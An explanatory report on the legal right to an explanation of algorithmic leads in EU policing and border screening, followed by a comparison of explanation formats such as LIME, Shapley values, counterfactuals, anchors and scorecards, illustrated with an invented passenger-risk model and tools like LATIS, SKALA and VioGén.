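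AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argued that the new right has limited practical value because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's. This is less true of policing, because Article 86 applies unless EU law already provides the same right, and the data-protection law for the police does not clearly do so. AlgoSoc also warned that a provider can remove the right by claiming an exemption from the high-risk class. Providers cannot claim that exemption for listed tools that profile people, but the right never covers tools outside the list, such as a burglary forecast for neighbourhoods.

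Two other limits matter more in police cases. First, EU or national law may create exceptions, so a legislature can restrict the right for investigations. Second, Article 86 refers to a decision taken by the deployer. If a passenger unit runs the tool and customs officers carry out the search, the unit can argue that it made no decision, and customs can argue that it was not the deployer. A court could treat the unit's referral as a decision, which would follow the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the text does not make clear whether a referral counts.

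The starting date is also unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but that version predates the July amendments, which postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027. It is uncertain whether someone can already demand an explanation of a system that its provider does not yet have to make interpretable. Agencies would be prudent to prepare for requests now.

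### What police data-protection law provides

The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, governs how police and criminal justice bodies process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The GDPR applies when the same bodies do other work. A border guard is usually under the GDPR when checking whether a visitor meets the entry conditions and under the directive when looking for drug traffickers, and the traveller may not know which the guard was doing.

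Article 11 of the directive resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, is always unlawful.

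Recital 38, in the directive's preamble, goes further than Article 11, which does not mention an explanation. The recital describes safeguards that include specific information and human intervention, in particular so that the person can give their view, "obtain an explanation of the decision reached" or challenge it. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a right by itself.

The right of access does not fill the gap either. Under Article 14 of the directive, a person can learn whether an agency processes data about them, see the data, and find out its purposes, legal basis, recipients and storage period, plus any available information about where it came from. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also covers the existence of automated decision-making, the logic involved and the expected consequences, but the directive has no equivalent. In the law journal article *Do algorithms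 rule the world?* (2019), Brkan expresses concern that the directive appears not to let people learn the reasons for an automated decision.

Member states can restrict even this narrower right for as long as necessary and proportionate, on five grounds:

- avoiding obstruction of inquiries or investigations
- protecting the prevention, detection and prosecution of crime
- public security
- national security
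- the rights and freedoms of others

The agency must normally explain a refusal in writing, but may leave out the reasons if giving them would defeat the purpose of the restriction. It must always record its reasons so that they are available to the supervisory authority, the independent body that enforces data-protection law.

The person can ask that authority to exercise the right on their behalf. Under Article 17, as published on EUR-Lex, the authority must tell them only that it has carried out the necessary checks and that they have a right to go to court. This reply can be the same whether or not the software ever flagged them. For data in a criminal case file, member states may apply their own procedural rules instead.

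### What a meaningful explanation contains

In another small consumer dispute, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU gave its fullest account of what an explanation involves. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she needed more information, but the company supplied none. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

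The next court appointed an expert, who called for the personal data the company had used, its formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let the woman check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal had led to the opposite conclusion.

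The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Even if the calculation is complex, the company has to describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

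For profiling like this, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, meaning an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. The Court did not require this format or say how many changes a company should describe.

The words "actually applied" may matter more for police tools than the choice of format, because they in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A readable account that misdescribes the model would not meet that requirement. The CJEU added that if the real profile differed from the one the company had reported, the company would have to explain how it had reached the real result.

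The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims protection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Legislatures cannot fix the outcome in advance.

Neither credit ruling directly binds a police force acting under the Law Enforcement Directive, since both interpret the GDPR. SCHUFA transfers fairly well because Article 11 of the Directive uses almost the same words about solely automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet transfers less easily because, although the Court relied partly on a GDPR recital that closely resembles the Directive's recital 38, it also had a GDPR article that expressly mentions the logic involved, and the Directive has no equivalent. A lawyer in a police case would have to argue that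 the "appropriate safeguards" in Article 11 include an explanation. That argument is possible but more ambitious, and it would help only against solely automated decisions.

In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU treated the credit profile that the company had generated as personal data that the woman could access. This part of the ruling could help more people. If the same holds under the directive, a traveller can request any risk score or flag attached to her name, subject to the restrictions. She might then obtain her score of 83 without any explanation of what produced it.

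### Passenger data and the right to a remedy

The passenger-data ruling binds police bodies directly. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* recounts how the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, brought the case to the Belgian Constitutional Court in July 2017. Belgium lets associations challenge a law without an affected individual, so the case did not depend on someone discovering that software had flagged them. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

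The CJEU upheld the PNR Directive only on a narrow reading. One result, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), is that member states may not use national legislation to process passenger data from flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

Several requirements affect what an agency can later explain. The criteria must take account of "exonerating" as well as "incriminating" circumstances and, even if neutrally worded, must not put people with protected characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Member states need clear rules so that different analysts treat similar matches alike. When police or customs act on a referral, the CJEU requires them to consider the individual review and, where applicable, prefer its result to that of the software.

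The person affected may need to understand the analyst's reasons. A passenger's right to understand how the criteria and programs work extends to the review criteria that the analyst applied. But she has no occasion to use that right if the agency never tells her there was a match.

The ban on criteria that change without human intervention also helps protect a passenger's access to a remedy. A model that stays fixed between human reviews avoids that ban, but an agency would still have to be able to explain why the model matched a particular passenger.

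The ruling applies only by analogy outside passenger data. The analogy is fairly strong for other EU screening schemes, because the judges drew on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies whenever a member state implements EU law. It is weaker for a local police tool that compares case files after a burglary, because such a tool does not screen millions of people who are under no suspicion.

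| Source of the right | When it applies | What the person can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions outside law enforcement | Procedure and principles actually applied | Restrictions in EU or national law; rights of others |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 14 | Police processing of the person's data | The data, its purpose, recipients and available information on origin | Five grounds for restriction; no mention of logic |
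| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's decision that uses a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exceptions in EU or national law |
| Passenger-data ruling | Police or customs action on a passenger match | How the criteria and programs work; in court, the criteria themselves | State security limits what the person sees in court |

### Germany's limits on automated analysis

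In a judgment of 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited when police may use such software at all. The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to link separate databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse was already doing this with a platform from the American company Palantir. The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep applying its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

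The court held that automated analysis interferes with a person's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because linking old records can produce new knowledge about someone. The severity of the interference depends on the kinds and amounts of data and on the method of analysis. Police may use the most intrusive forms only when there is at least a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. The two laws set this threshold too low.

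In the court's view, self-learning software increases the interference because it may generate suspicious patterns that no officer devised and produce results that people can no longer trace. Police may therefore use it only with special procedural safeguards that compensate for this. The judgment binds German authorities, and courts elsewhere can draw on its reasoning, but it does not set out how to explain an individual lead. An analyst could also explain a lead clearly and faithfully and still have had no legal basis for running the search.

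### A refused travel authorisation

ETIAS, the EU's planned screening of visa-exempt visitors, will test these ideas on a different kind of decision. It had not started by the summer of 2026, so there is no practice to assess yet, but Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, which governs it, sets out the manual processing in some detail.

When the automated check produces a hit, the central unit at Frontex checks whether the hit concerns the applicant. If it does, or if doubts remain, the application goes to the national unit of the responsible member state, which may ask for more documents and, in exceptional cases, an interview. If the hit comes from the screening rules, the national unit must assess the risk individually and may never refuse an application automatically because the applicant fits a risk indicator.

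A refused applicant receives a statement of the grounds and can appeal in the state that refused the application. The regulation lists the possible grounds in general terms, so the notice may state that the applicant poses a security risk without identifying the indicator that first drew attention to them, which leaves the applicant little to rebut. The refusal falls under the GDPR, so Dun & Bradstreet is directly relevant if a court finds that the decision was solely automated. If the national unit really did assess the application individually, the right to an explanation in that case would not apply, and the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 and the appeal.

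ETIAS applicants are at least better placed than most people who become the subject of a lead, because those who are refused know that something happened.

### Disclosure in a criminal trial

In a criminal trial, the defence may need technical details that no data-protection request would produce. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court considered a robbery prosecution that relied on a facial-recognition search. Local detectives had sent surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still from it and ran the search, which returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of photo arrays. His lawyers asked for details of the search, but the trial judge denied the request.

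The appeal court reversed that decision and ordered disclosure. The defence had asked for details including the software's identity and error rates, the database, any changes to the image, the other candidates and the qualifications of the person who ran the search. The judges considered these details relevant to whether the technology was reliable and whether someone else might have committed the robbery.

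The match was only an investigative lead, but this did not help the prosecution because the match had determined whose photograph the witnesses saw. An error in it could therefore have carried over into evidence that seemed independent. A list of other high-ranking candidates might point to another suspect, which an explanation of Arteaga's own match would not do.

The order rested on an accused person's right to a defence and has no force in Europe. If officers search someone and release them, there is no criminal trial in which that person can demand such material. They could challenge the search in court, and the judges would then have access, under the CJEU's passenger-data ruling, to the criteria and to how the programs work.

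### A traveller flagged, searched and released

Suppose Marta books a flight from Bogotá to Madrid the day before departure because her mother has gone into hospital. She pays cash at a travel agency and plans to stay three days. A machine-learning model with fixed, human-approved criteria flags her booking for possible drug trafficking, and an analyst at the Passenger Information Unit passes the case to customs. Officers search her bags, question her for ninety minutes, find nothing and let her go.

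Marta may not know that software played any part. The national law that implements the directive lets her ask both the unit and customs, free of charge, whether they hold data about her, where it came from and who received it. Her request should expressly cover any score or flag. She can also ask them to correct mistakes, or to add a statement about the hospital to an incomplete record.

If Article 86 already applies and no exception covers the case, it allows her to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She should ask both bodies, because each may regard the other as responsible. She can ask customs to explain how the criteria, the programs and the individual review work, in enough detail for her to decide whether to sue.

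A useful reply might read: "Software compared your booking with criteria for drug trafficking on this route. The timing of the booking, the payment method and the length of stay contributed to the match. An analyst reviewed it, found no other explanation in the booking and referred it to us. We searched your luggage because of that referral and found nothing." This tells Marta what to dispute. She can point out that the analyst had no information about her mother, and ask whether the same criteria fall mainly on travellers of one ethnic origin.

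An agency could probably withhold the exact cut-off for a late booking, the weight given to paying in cash, the names of other passengers and details of a current operation. If the supplier claims that the model is a trade secret, Dun & Bradstreet suggests, by analogy, that the agency should give the model's details to the supervisory authority or court instead of treating the claim as final. The agency can do that only if its contract with the supplier gives it access to those details.

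If the agencies refuse to say anything, they must document why. Marta can turn to the supervisory authority, which may report only that it has completed its checks, and then to a court. The judges must be able to see the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and Marta must be able to see them too unless state security is under threat. A general wish to keep police methods confidential does not justify withholding them from her once the case is in court.

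Agencies can explain a lead to the person affected or to a court only if they can reconstruct what happened. Under the directive, as published on EUR-Lex, they must log when they consult or disclose data, recording the date, time, justification and, as far as possible, the person responsible. They must also keep a general record of their processing that mentions any profiling. The CJEU also requires passenger units to document individual reviews.

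These duties do not clearly cover everything needed for a faithful answer to Marta. The agencies should also have kept:

- the version of the model and criteria in force when it scored her booking
- the data it received and the output it produced
- the explanation that the analyst saw
- the facts for and against suspicion that the analyst considered
- what customs did, why, and with what result

If the supplier has since retrained the model, running her booking through the new version would not show why the old one flagged her. If the analyst clicked "refer" without writing a reason, anyone who supplies one three months later is guessing. The AI Act only requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the agencies should preserve the whole record as soon as a request arrives.

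### How much secrecy does policing need?

The case for secrecy is stronger here than in consumer credit. A borrower who learns that paying off a debt would raise her score may become a better borrower by doing so, but a drug courier who learns that booking a week earlier and paying by card would have avoided the search can make those changes and keep smuggling. Counterfactual explanations show people what to change to get a different result, which makes them useful to offenders for the same reason they are useful to everyone else.

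A single reply may reveal little, but a trafficking group can collect several. It could send four people with clean luggage, each varying the payment, timing or route, and compare the replies. Even a reply that no flag exists can help the group, since it shows which arrangement passed unnoticed. This is a reasonable argument for neutral replies while an investigation is running.

But a person who does not know about a match cannot correct the facts behind it. The supervisory authority can inspect the model, but it will not know about the hospital unless Marta mentions it, and she has no reason to do so unless someone tells her that the late booking mattered. Secrecy also hides the agency's mistakes. In Dun & Bradstreet, the company's account appeared to contradict the profile behind the refusal, and this emerged only because the woman kept litigating over what the company had told her.

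Some details are riskier to disclose than others. An offender can easily change payment method but not age or past travel, so disclosing that the model used age or travel helps an offender less. Revealing an exact threshold is more dangerous than revealing the type of information used. The risk also falls once an operation has ended or the agency has replaced the criteria, and the directive allows restrictions only for as long as they are necessary.

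A sensible compromise would be for the agency to tell the person that software contributed, which types of information mattered and what the human reviewer concluded, and to disclose thresholds and weights only to the supervisory authority and the court. This will sometimes reveal too much to the person, for example when a rule has only two conditions and naming them reveals the whole rule. The agency can then justify saying less, but it should have to do so to someone who can see the rule.

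A weakness of closed review is that the reviewing body hears mainly from the agency. The body also needs people who understand the software. The CJEU said that supervisory authorities and data protection officers must have the material and human resources for their reviews. Without those resources, sending the secret parts to an authority satisfies the procedure but does little for Marta.

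## Choosing what the tool shows the analyst

The AI Act requires output that analysts can interpret but leaves the format to the provider. The best format depends on what the analyst has to do next. An analyst facing 400 flags in one shift needs to know which to open first. After opening one, the analyst needs to check whether the facts behind it are correct, and few displays help with both tasks.

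An invented model makes the formats easier to compare. It scores airline bookings from 0 to 100 for possible drug trafficking, based only on whether the passenger paid cash and whether she booked within two days of departure. It flags every booking that scores 25 or more.

| | Booked early | Booked late |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid by card** | 2 | 6 |
| **Paid cash** | 10 | 30 |

The software has flagged a passenger who paid cash and booked late, so her score is 30.

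### Scores and bands

Most models of this kind compute a number for each case. The developer can display it as a score or divide the range into bands such as low, medium and high. Either format is enough to order a queue, but neither shows why a case was ranked where it was, so an analyst who opens the file has no starting point for the review.

A score is a probability only if the developer has calibrated it, so that about 30% of bookings scored 30 turn out to involve trafficking. Checking calibration takes outcome data, which passenger units often lack. Without that check, an analyst knows only that the model ranks a booking scored 30 above one scored 20. The display also has to name the event the score refers to, because the chance that two records belong to the same person is very different from the chance that this person has committed a crime.

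British investigators asked for a confidence score. Nowack and colleagues suggest showing it either as a number from 0 to 1 or on the "probability yardstick" that intelligence analysts use, which runs from "Remote chance" to "Almost certain". They think low scores can be useful too, since investigators could take a partial result and look for other sources. Words are easier to read than decimals, but it is dangerous to label an uncalibrated score "almost certain".

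Grouping scores into bands discards information. A single cut-off at 25 puts scores of 25 and 95 in the same band and 24 in a different one. The cut-off often reflects how many cases the staff can handle. If an agency hires more analysts and lowers the cut-off to 10, passengers who pay cash and book early become "high risk" even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

### Feature attribution with LIME

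One widely used way to work out each input's share of the score is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any model. The program makes many variants of the record by switching some of its features off, and runs the model on each variant. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original record. The simple model is the explanation:

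ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, x is the record, and g is a candidate explanation from a class G of simple models. L measures how badly g reproduces the output of f near x, with πₓ setting how much each variant counts. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short. For the linear version, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

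L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is a variant of the record and z′ lists which features are switched on in it.

The invented model has only four possible bookings. If all four count equally, the best linear fit starts at −2 and adds 16 for cash and 12 for late booking. It gives the flagged passenger 26 instead of the model's 30, because a linear formula cannot reproduce a jump that happens only when both features are present.

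If the program instead puts nearly all the weight on the bookings closest to hers, those that differ in at most one feature, the shares become 24 for cash and 20 for late booking. Both sets of numbers are correct results of the method, and they differ because of a technical setting that analysts usually don't see. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may not be faithful to the model if the model is highly non-linear even close to the record. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and showing that estimate to the user. An agency could ask its supplier for this figure.

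### Feature attribution with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to explanations under the name SHAP. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the score and a base value. The share of feature i is:

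φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the amount feature i adds to the score when it joins that group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount feature i adds to the score across all orderings.

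With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half. Call cash payment A and late booking B.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 − 2 = 8 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 30 − 6 = 24 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| **Average** | **16** | **12** |

The shares sum to 28, the difference between her score of 30 and the base value of 2. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares and the base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

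These properties concern the model's arithmetic, and the 28 points don't show whether the traveller is guilty. Her score would be 30, and the 28 points would split into 16 and 12, whether she was carrying cocaine or visiting her mother in hospital. The explanation would look equally tidy if the model were badly trained. Percentages make the split easier to misread, because 16 out of 28 becomes "cash payment: 57%", which an analyst in a hurry could mistake for a probability.

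Shapley shares also don't show what would happen if one fact were different. Cash has a share of 16, but if she had paid by card, her score would have been 24 points lower, at 6. On its own, cash adds only 8 points to the base value, and late booking adds only 4. The other 16 points appear only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them evenly. An analyst who sees only the shares cannot tell that the combination accounts for most of the score.

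The result also depends on what the passenger is compared with. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that methods based on the same formula give different answers because they switch features off in different ways. One approach replaces each value with the value in a baseline record. The shares of 16 and 12 come from comparing the passenger with someone who paid by card and booked early. On a route where most people pay cash, the agency might reasonably choose a baseline passenger who paid cash and booked early, and who scores 10. Late booking then gets 20 points and cash gets none. A display should therefore state the comparison in words, such as "compared with a passenger who paid by card and booked early".

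Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features have 1,024 possible combinations and 120 have more than 10³⁶, so programs usually sample combinations or use shortcuts designed for one type of model. Some shortcuts assume that the features are independent, which is doubtful for payment method and booking time if people who buy at the last minute also tend to pay cash.

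Attributions are probably most useful to auditors, who can use them to look for inputs that should not affect the result. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A police auditor might similarly find that a risk score depends on the code of the station that entered the record. An analyst with a single lead can use attributions mainly to decide which fields to check first.

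### Counterfactuals

To build a counterfactual, the program usually searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If the tool flags scores of 25 or more, the program looks for the altered record x′ that is closest to the original record x, as measured by the distance d(x, x′), and has a score f(x′) below 25.

The developer has to decide which changes count as small, for example whether paying by card is a smaller change than booking a week earlier. The developer also has to hold some inputs constant, such as age, because knowing that a younger passenger would not have been flagged is of little use, except perhaps to an auditor looking for discrimination. With many inputs there can be hundreds of valid counterfactuals, but a display has room for only two or three, and the analyst may assume that the facts in those are the only ones that mattered.

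*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses counterfactuals as a way to understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. A counterfactual shows the analyst facts the flag depends on, and therefore which facts are most worth verifying.

A counterfactual explanation describes only how the model behaves. Even if paying by card would have lowered this passenger's score, that does not mean card payers smuggle less. Counterfactuals also work poorly when nobody can check or imagine the change. "With two fewer burglaries nearby in the past fortnight, the software would not have flagged this neighbourhood" may be true, but it gives a patrol commander nothing to look into.

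### Short sufficient rules

An anchor is a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same output, whatever the values of the other inputs. For a rule r, *MAnchors* (2025) defines two measures. Coverage is how large a region of possible records satisfies the rule. Precision is how often the model gives those records the same output as the record in question:

Precision(r) = E[ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ], for variants z of x that satisfy r

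The program picks the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision very probably reaches a set level, such as 95%. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, explains that the program has to estimate precision from samples and cannot try every possible rule.

In the invented model, "paid cash and booked late" always leads to a flag. If one in five cash payers books late, "paid cash" alone has a precision of 20%, so the anchor needs both conditions. It therefore shows the combination that the Shapley shares split in two. But it gives no weights, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so an analyst cannot see which condition contributes more.

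The word "precision" could mislead analysts, because an anchor's precision measures agreement with the model, not the share of leads that turn out to be right. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words in a document produce a positive classification with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. A rule could have the same precision when 7% of the passenger leads it describes are right. Displays should call the figure something else, such as "agreement with the model".

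Anchors work best for leads that score well above the cut-off. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which used them to explain an astronomy classifier, warns that anchors near the boundary between two outputs can become complicated or cover very few cases. In a lead-generation tool, this affects leads just above the cut-off, for which an analyst may most want a simple reason. Anchors suit leads that recur in much the same form, because a supervisor can read the rule once and consider whether it is a sensible ground for attention.

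### Similar past cases

The software can also find the past records most similar to the new one, by some distance measure, and show how those cases turned out. This suits people who already reason from past cases, and it is the only format here that includes outcomes from outside the model.

The choice of which past cases to show matters a great deal. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of predicted crime hotspots that included a similar case from police records in which officers had caught offenders. One successful case makes any prediction look good. A fairer display would be: "Of the 50 searched passengers whose bookings most resembled this one, customs found drugs on four." This gives the analyst the precision for this kind of lead, 8%, in a form that is easy to grasp.

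Few agencies could produce that sentence today, because it depends on outcome data, which covers only people whom officers searched. "Similar" means similar in the recorded fields, so two bookings can look identical when one passenger is a courier and the other has a sick mother. The display exposes information about other people, so it should show only counts unless the analyst has a reason to open the individual files.

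### The chain of records behind a lead

A record trail lists the entries behind a lead, with their sources and dates, and the steps the software took to join them. It requires a system that tracks where its data came from, but no special mathematics. It suits leads that consist of a link, such as one between two people with the same phone number or between a person and an address.

A trail does not show how much weight each entry carried. Long trails can also connect almost anyone to anyone. A mobile number given by two passengers may be meaningful, but it means very little if it belongs to a travel agency and appears on 3,000 bookings. The display should therefore show how many other records share each link.

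The lead about the flagged passenger reads very differently in the two formats. As a counterfactual, it would be:

> This booking scored 30, above the cut-off of 25. It would have scored 6 if paid for by card, or 10 if made early.

As a record trail, it would be:

> A travel agency created the booking on 3 March at 16:12 for a flight on 4 March at 11:40. The payment field contains "cash". The airline sent the data on 3 March at 18:00. Version 14 of the model flagged the booking at 18:05.

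An analyst can verify the counterfactual by running the model again with one value changed. This confirms how the software behaves, but not whether the passenger actually paid cash. With the record trail, the analyst can open the booking, compare the times and ask the agency about the payment. Suppose the agency replies that its system also enters "cash" for bank transfers. The analyst has found an error through the record trail, but needs the counterfactual to see that it matters, because the score could drop to 6 without the cash payment. The two explanations are much more useful together than either is alone, but the analyst still won't learn from them about the hospital, which appears in neither the booking nor the model.

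### Heat maps on images

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. LIME can produce one by dividing the picture into patches of similar pixels, greying out different combinations of patches and running the model on each version. In 2016, this took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes per image for a large neural network, compared with under three seconds for a model that worked on text. Newer hardware has shortened the process, but an agency should still ask how long analysts will wait.

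A heat map is useful when the analyst needs to know where to look. If software flags an X-ray of a suitcase, the map marks the suspect area, and the analyst can see at once if it is only the airline's label. A heat map is much less informative when the model responded to a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no set of highlighted patches can explain. Poor lighting in camera footage could cause the same problem. For face matching, a bright area around the eyes shows where the software found similarity, but not how many other people have similar eyes.

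### Prose

Developers can fill a fixed template with values from the model, or have a language model write the text. Templates are limited but predictable. The one used by Mehrotra and colleagues names the hotspot and the data behind it, gives a confidence percentage, lists the main factors with their percentages, and adds a similar case and the weather. It is easy to read but puts several kinds of percentage in one paragraph. It also attributes the difference between the confidence score and 100% to "potential unknowns". A calibrated score of 70% means that about three in ten such predictions are wrong, but this wording suggests that those errors come from missing data.

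A language model can adapt the text to the case and answer follow-up questions, but the reasons it gives may have had no effect on the score. A safer design computes the attributions and retrieves the records first, then uses the language model only to put them into words. Each sentence should link to the value or record that supports it. If a supplier can't provide those links, a template is probably better.

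Generated prose is more clearly useful for long documents. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the 2025 AI inventory of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes such a use at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A language model adds a short summary to tips that members of the public submit online, so that analysts have a general idea of each tip before they review its details. The summary condenses what the informant wrote but does not explain why the tip was categorised as urgent, so a display should keep the summary separate from any such explanation. Because analysts read the summary first, an error in it can affect how they read the original.

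### A model the analyst can read

"The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," wrote Lundberg and Lee. The invented model is small enough to print in full as a scorecard:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every booking | 2 |
| Paid cash | 8 |
| Booked late | 4 |
| Both together | 16 |
| **Total** | **30** |

This is as short as the Shapley explanation but contains more information. The analyst can see that neither fact matters much alone and can work out every counterfactual by hand.

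The two formats are closely related when a model only adds up separate points, with no line for combinations. If the inputs are also independent, the Shapley share of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Suppose such a scorecard gives 8 points for paying cash, and a quarter of all passengers pay cash. For a passenger who pays cash, the Shapley share for that payment is 8 × (1 − 0.25) = 6. The scorecard's 8 is easier to understand because it does not depend on what other passengers do.

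Scorecards stop being readable when they get long. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction based on hundreds of features, even if they can see every weight. Smugglers could also learn a readable scorecard more easily than a complex model.

The usual objection to scorecards is that complex models often predict more accurately on large datasets. Before it buys, an agency should ask the supplier to build the best scorecard it can from the same data, then compare how many correct leads each model finds for the same number of flags. If the scorecard finds 76 people of interest and the complex model finds 80, the agency would have to consider whether finding four more people justifies using a model that its analysts can't read.

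### What existing tools are documented to show

Public documentation is much better for research prototypes than for tools in daily use. The best-documented example is LATIS, which researchers developed with Britain's National Crime Agency to link serious sexual offences. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes its display in detail.

An analyst selects an offence, and the tool ranks other offences from a database of about 37,000 cases by the probability, from 0 to 1, that the same person committed them. The version in the study showed the top 20. Each probability has a bar and five coloured cells next to it, with one cell for each feature of the model: similarity of method, distance, time between the offences, difference in time of day and difference in the victims' ages. A stronger colour means that the feature contributed more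 to the score. The description does not include the method used to calculate these contributions, so they could be Shapley values or something simpler.

Two more displays let the analyst compare cases. A radar plot shows how similar two offences are on each feature, relative to the whole database. A behavioural matrix has a column for each recorded behaviour and a row for each offence, with a coloured cell where the behaviour occurred. The matrix does not depend on the model's predictions, so analysts can use it to check them. It also serves as a record trail for a crime link and reproduces a chart that analysts used to compile by hand.

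During the study, participants noticed that the radar plot contained wrong data. Such errors can affect any format, however good the method behind it. The developers were still refining the tool after the study, and Woodhams and colleagues called for further versions before wider deployment.

In early 2025, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues studied SKALA, the burglary forecast used by the police in North Rhine-Westphalia, for *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*. At the start of each week, SKALA estimates the probability of burglaries for every residential quarter. Analysts at the regional agencies evaluate the forecasts and pass them on to operational units. At the time of the study, SKALA had no explanation method, but analysts had a list of frequently asked questions and could contact the SKALA team.

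The researchers built a prototype that showed a map, ten attributes of the selected quarter and a menu of questions. It used LIME to estimate feature importance, and also offered counterfactuals and anchors. It could also show how the output changes when one attribute varies and the rest stay fixed. The answers came from templates.

The researchers had no access to the real SKALA model, so their prototype could explain only a substitute trained to imitate it. Most of the substitute's inputs were statistics, such as the number of offences within a certain radius and period, or the shortest interval between them. The police analysts who tried the prototype found some of these inputs hard to relate to their work, and no explanation format can make the inputs themselves clearer. Developers should therefore choose understandable inputs before they choose an explanation method.

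Spain's VioGén system produces a risk level for women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order governing the current version, took effect in June 2025 and reports that police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007. According to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025), the system now has four levels (low, medium, high and extreme). Each level comes with mandatory protection measures, so it largely determines the police response.

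The opening provisions of the order define the procedure and its terms but do not describe what officers see on the screen. Officers fill in the questionnaires used for the assessment themselves, so they know the inputs. It is less clear whether the system shows them which answers raised the level.

An officer who sees only "medium risk" cannot tell from it how accurate the tool is. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* evaluated an older version by following 7,147 new complaints for 320 days. Police recorded further violence in 14.3% of them. The tool had flagged 79% of these cases, but it had also flagged 65% of the others. Police recorded further violence in 17% of the flagged cases, only slightly above the overall rate, and in 9% of the unflagged ones. Police protection may have prevented some attacks, which would make the tool look less accurate than it was.

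Passenger screening is even less well documented. The CJEU's ruling specifies what analysts must be able to verify when a rule matches a passenger, but not what their software displays. It is unconfirmed whether they see the full rule and the matching fields, only the rule's name, or just an alert. The difference is considerable because the full rule completely explains the match, while an analyst who sees just an alert gets no explanation.

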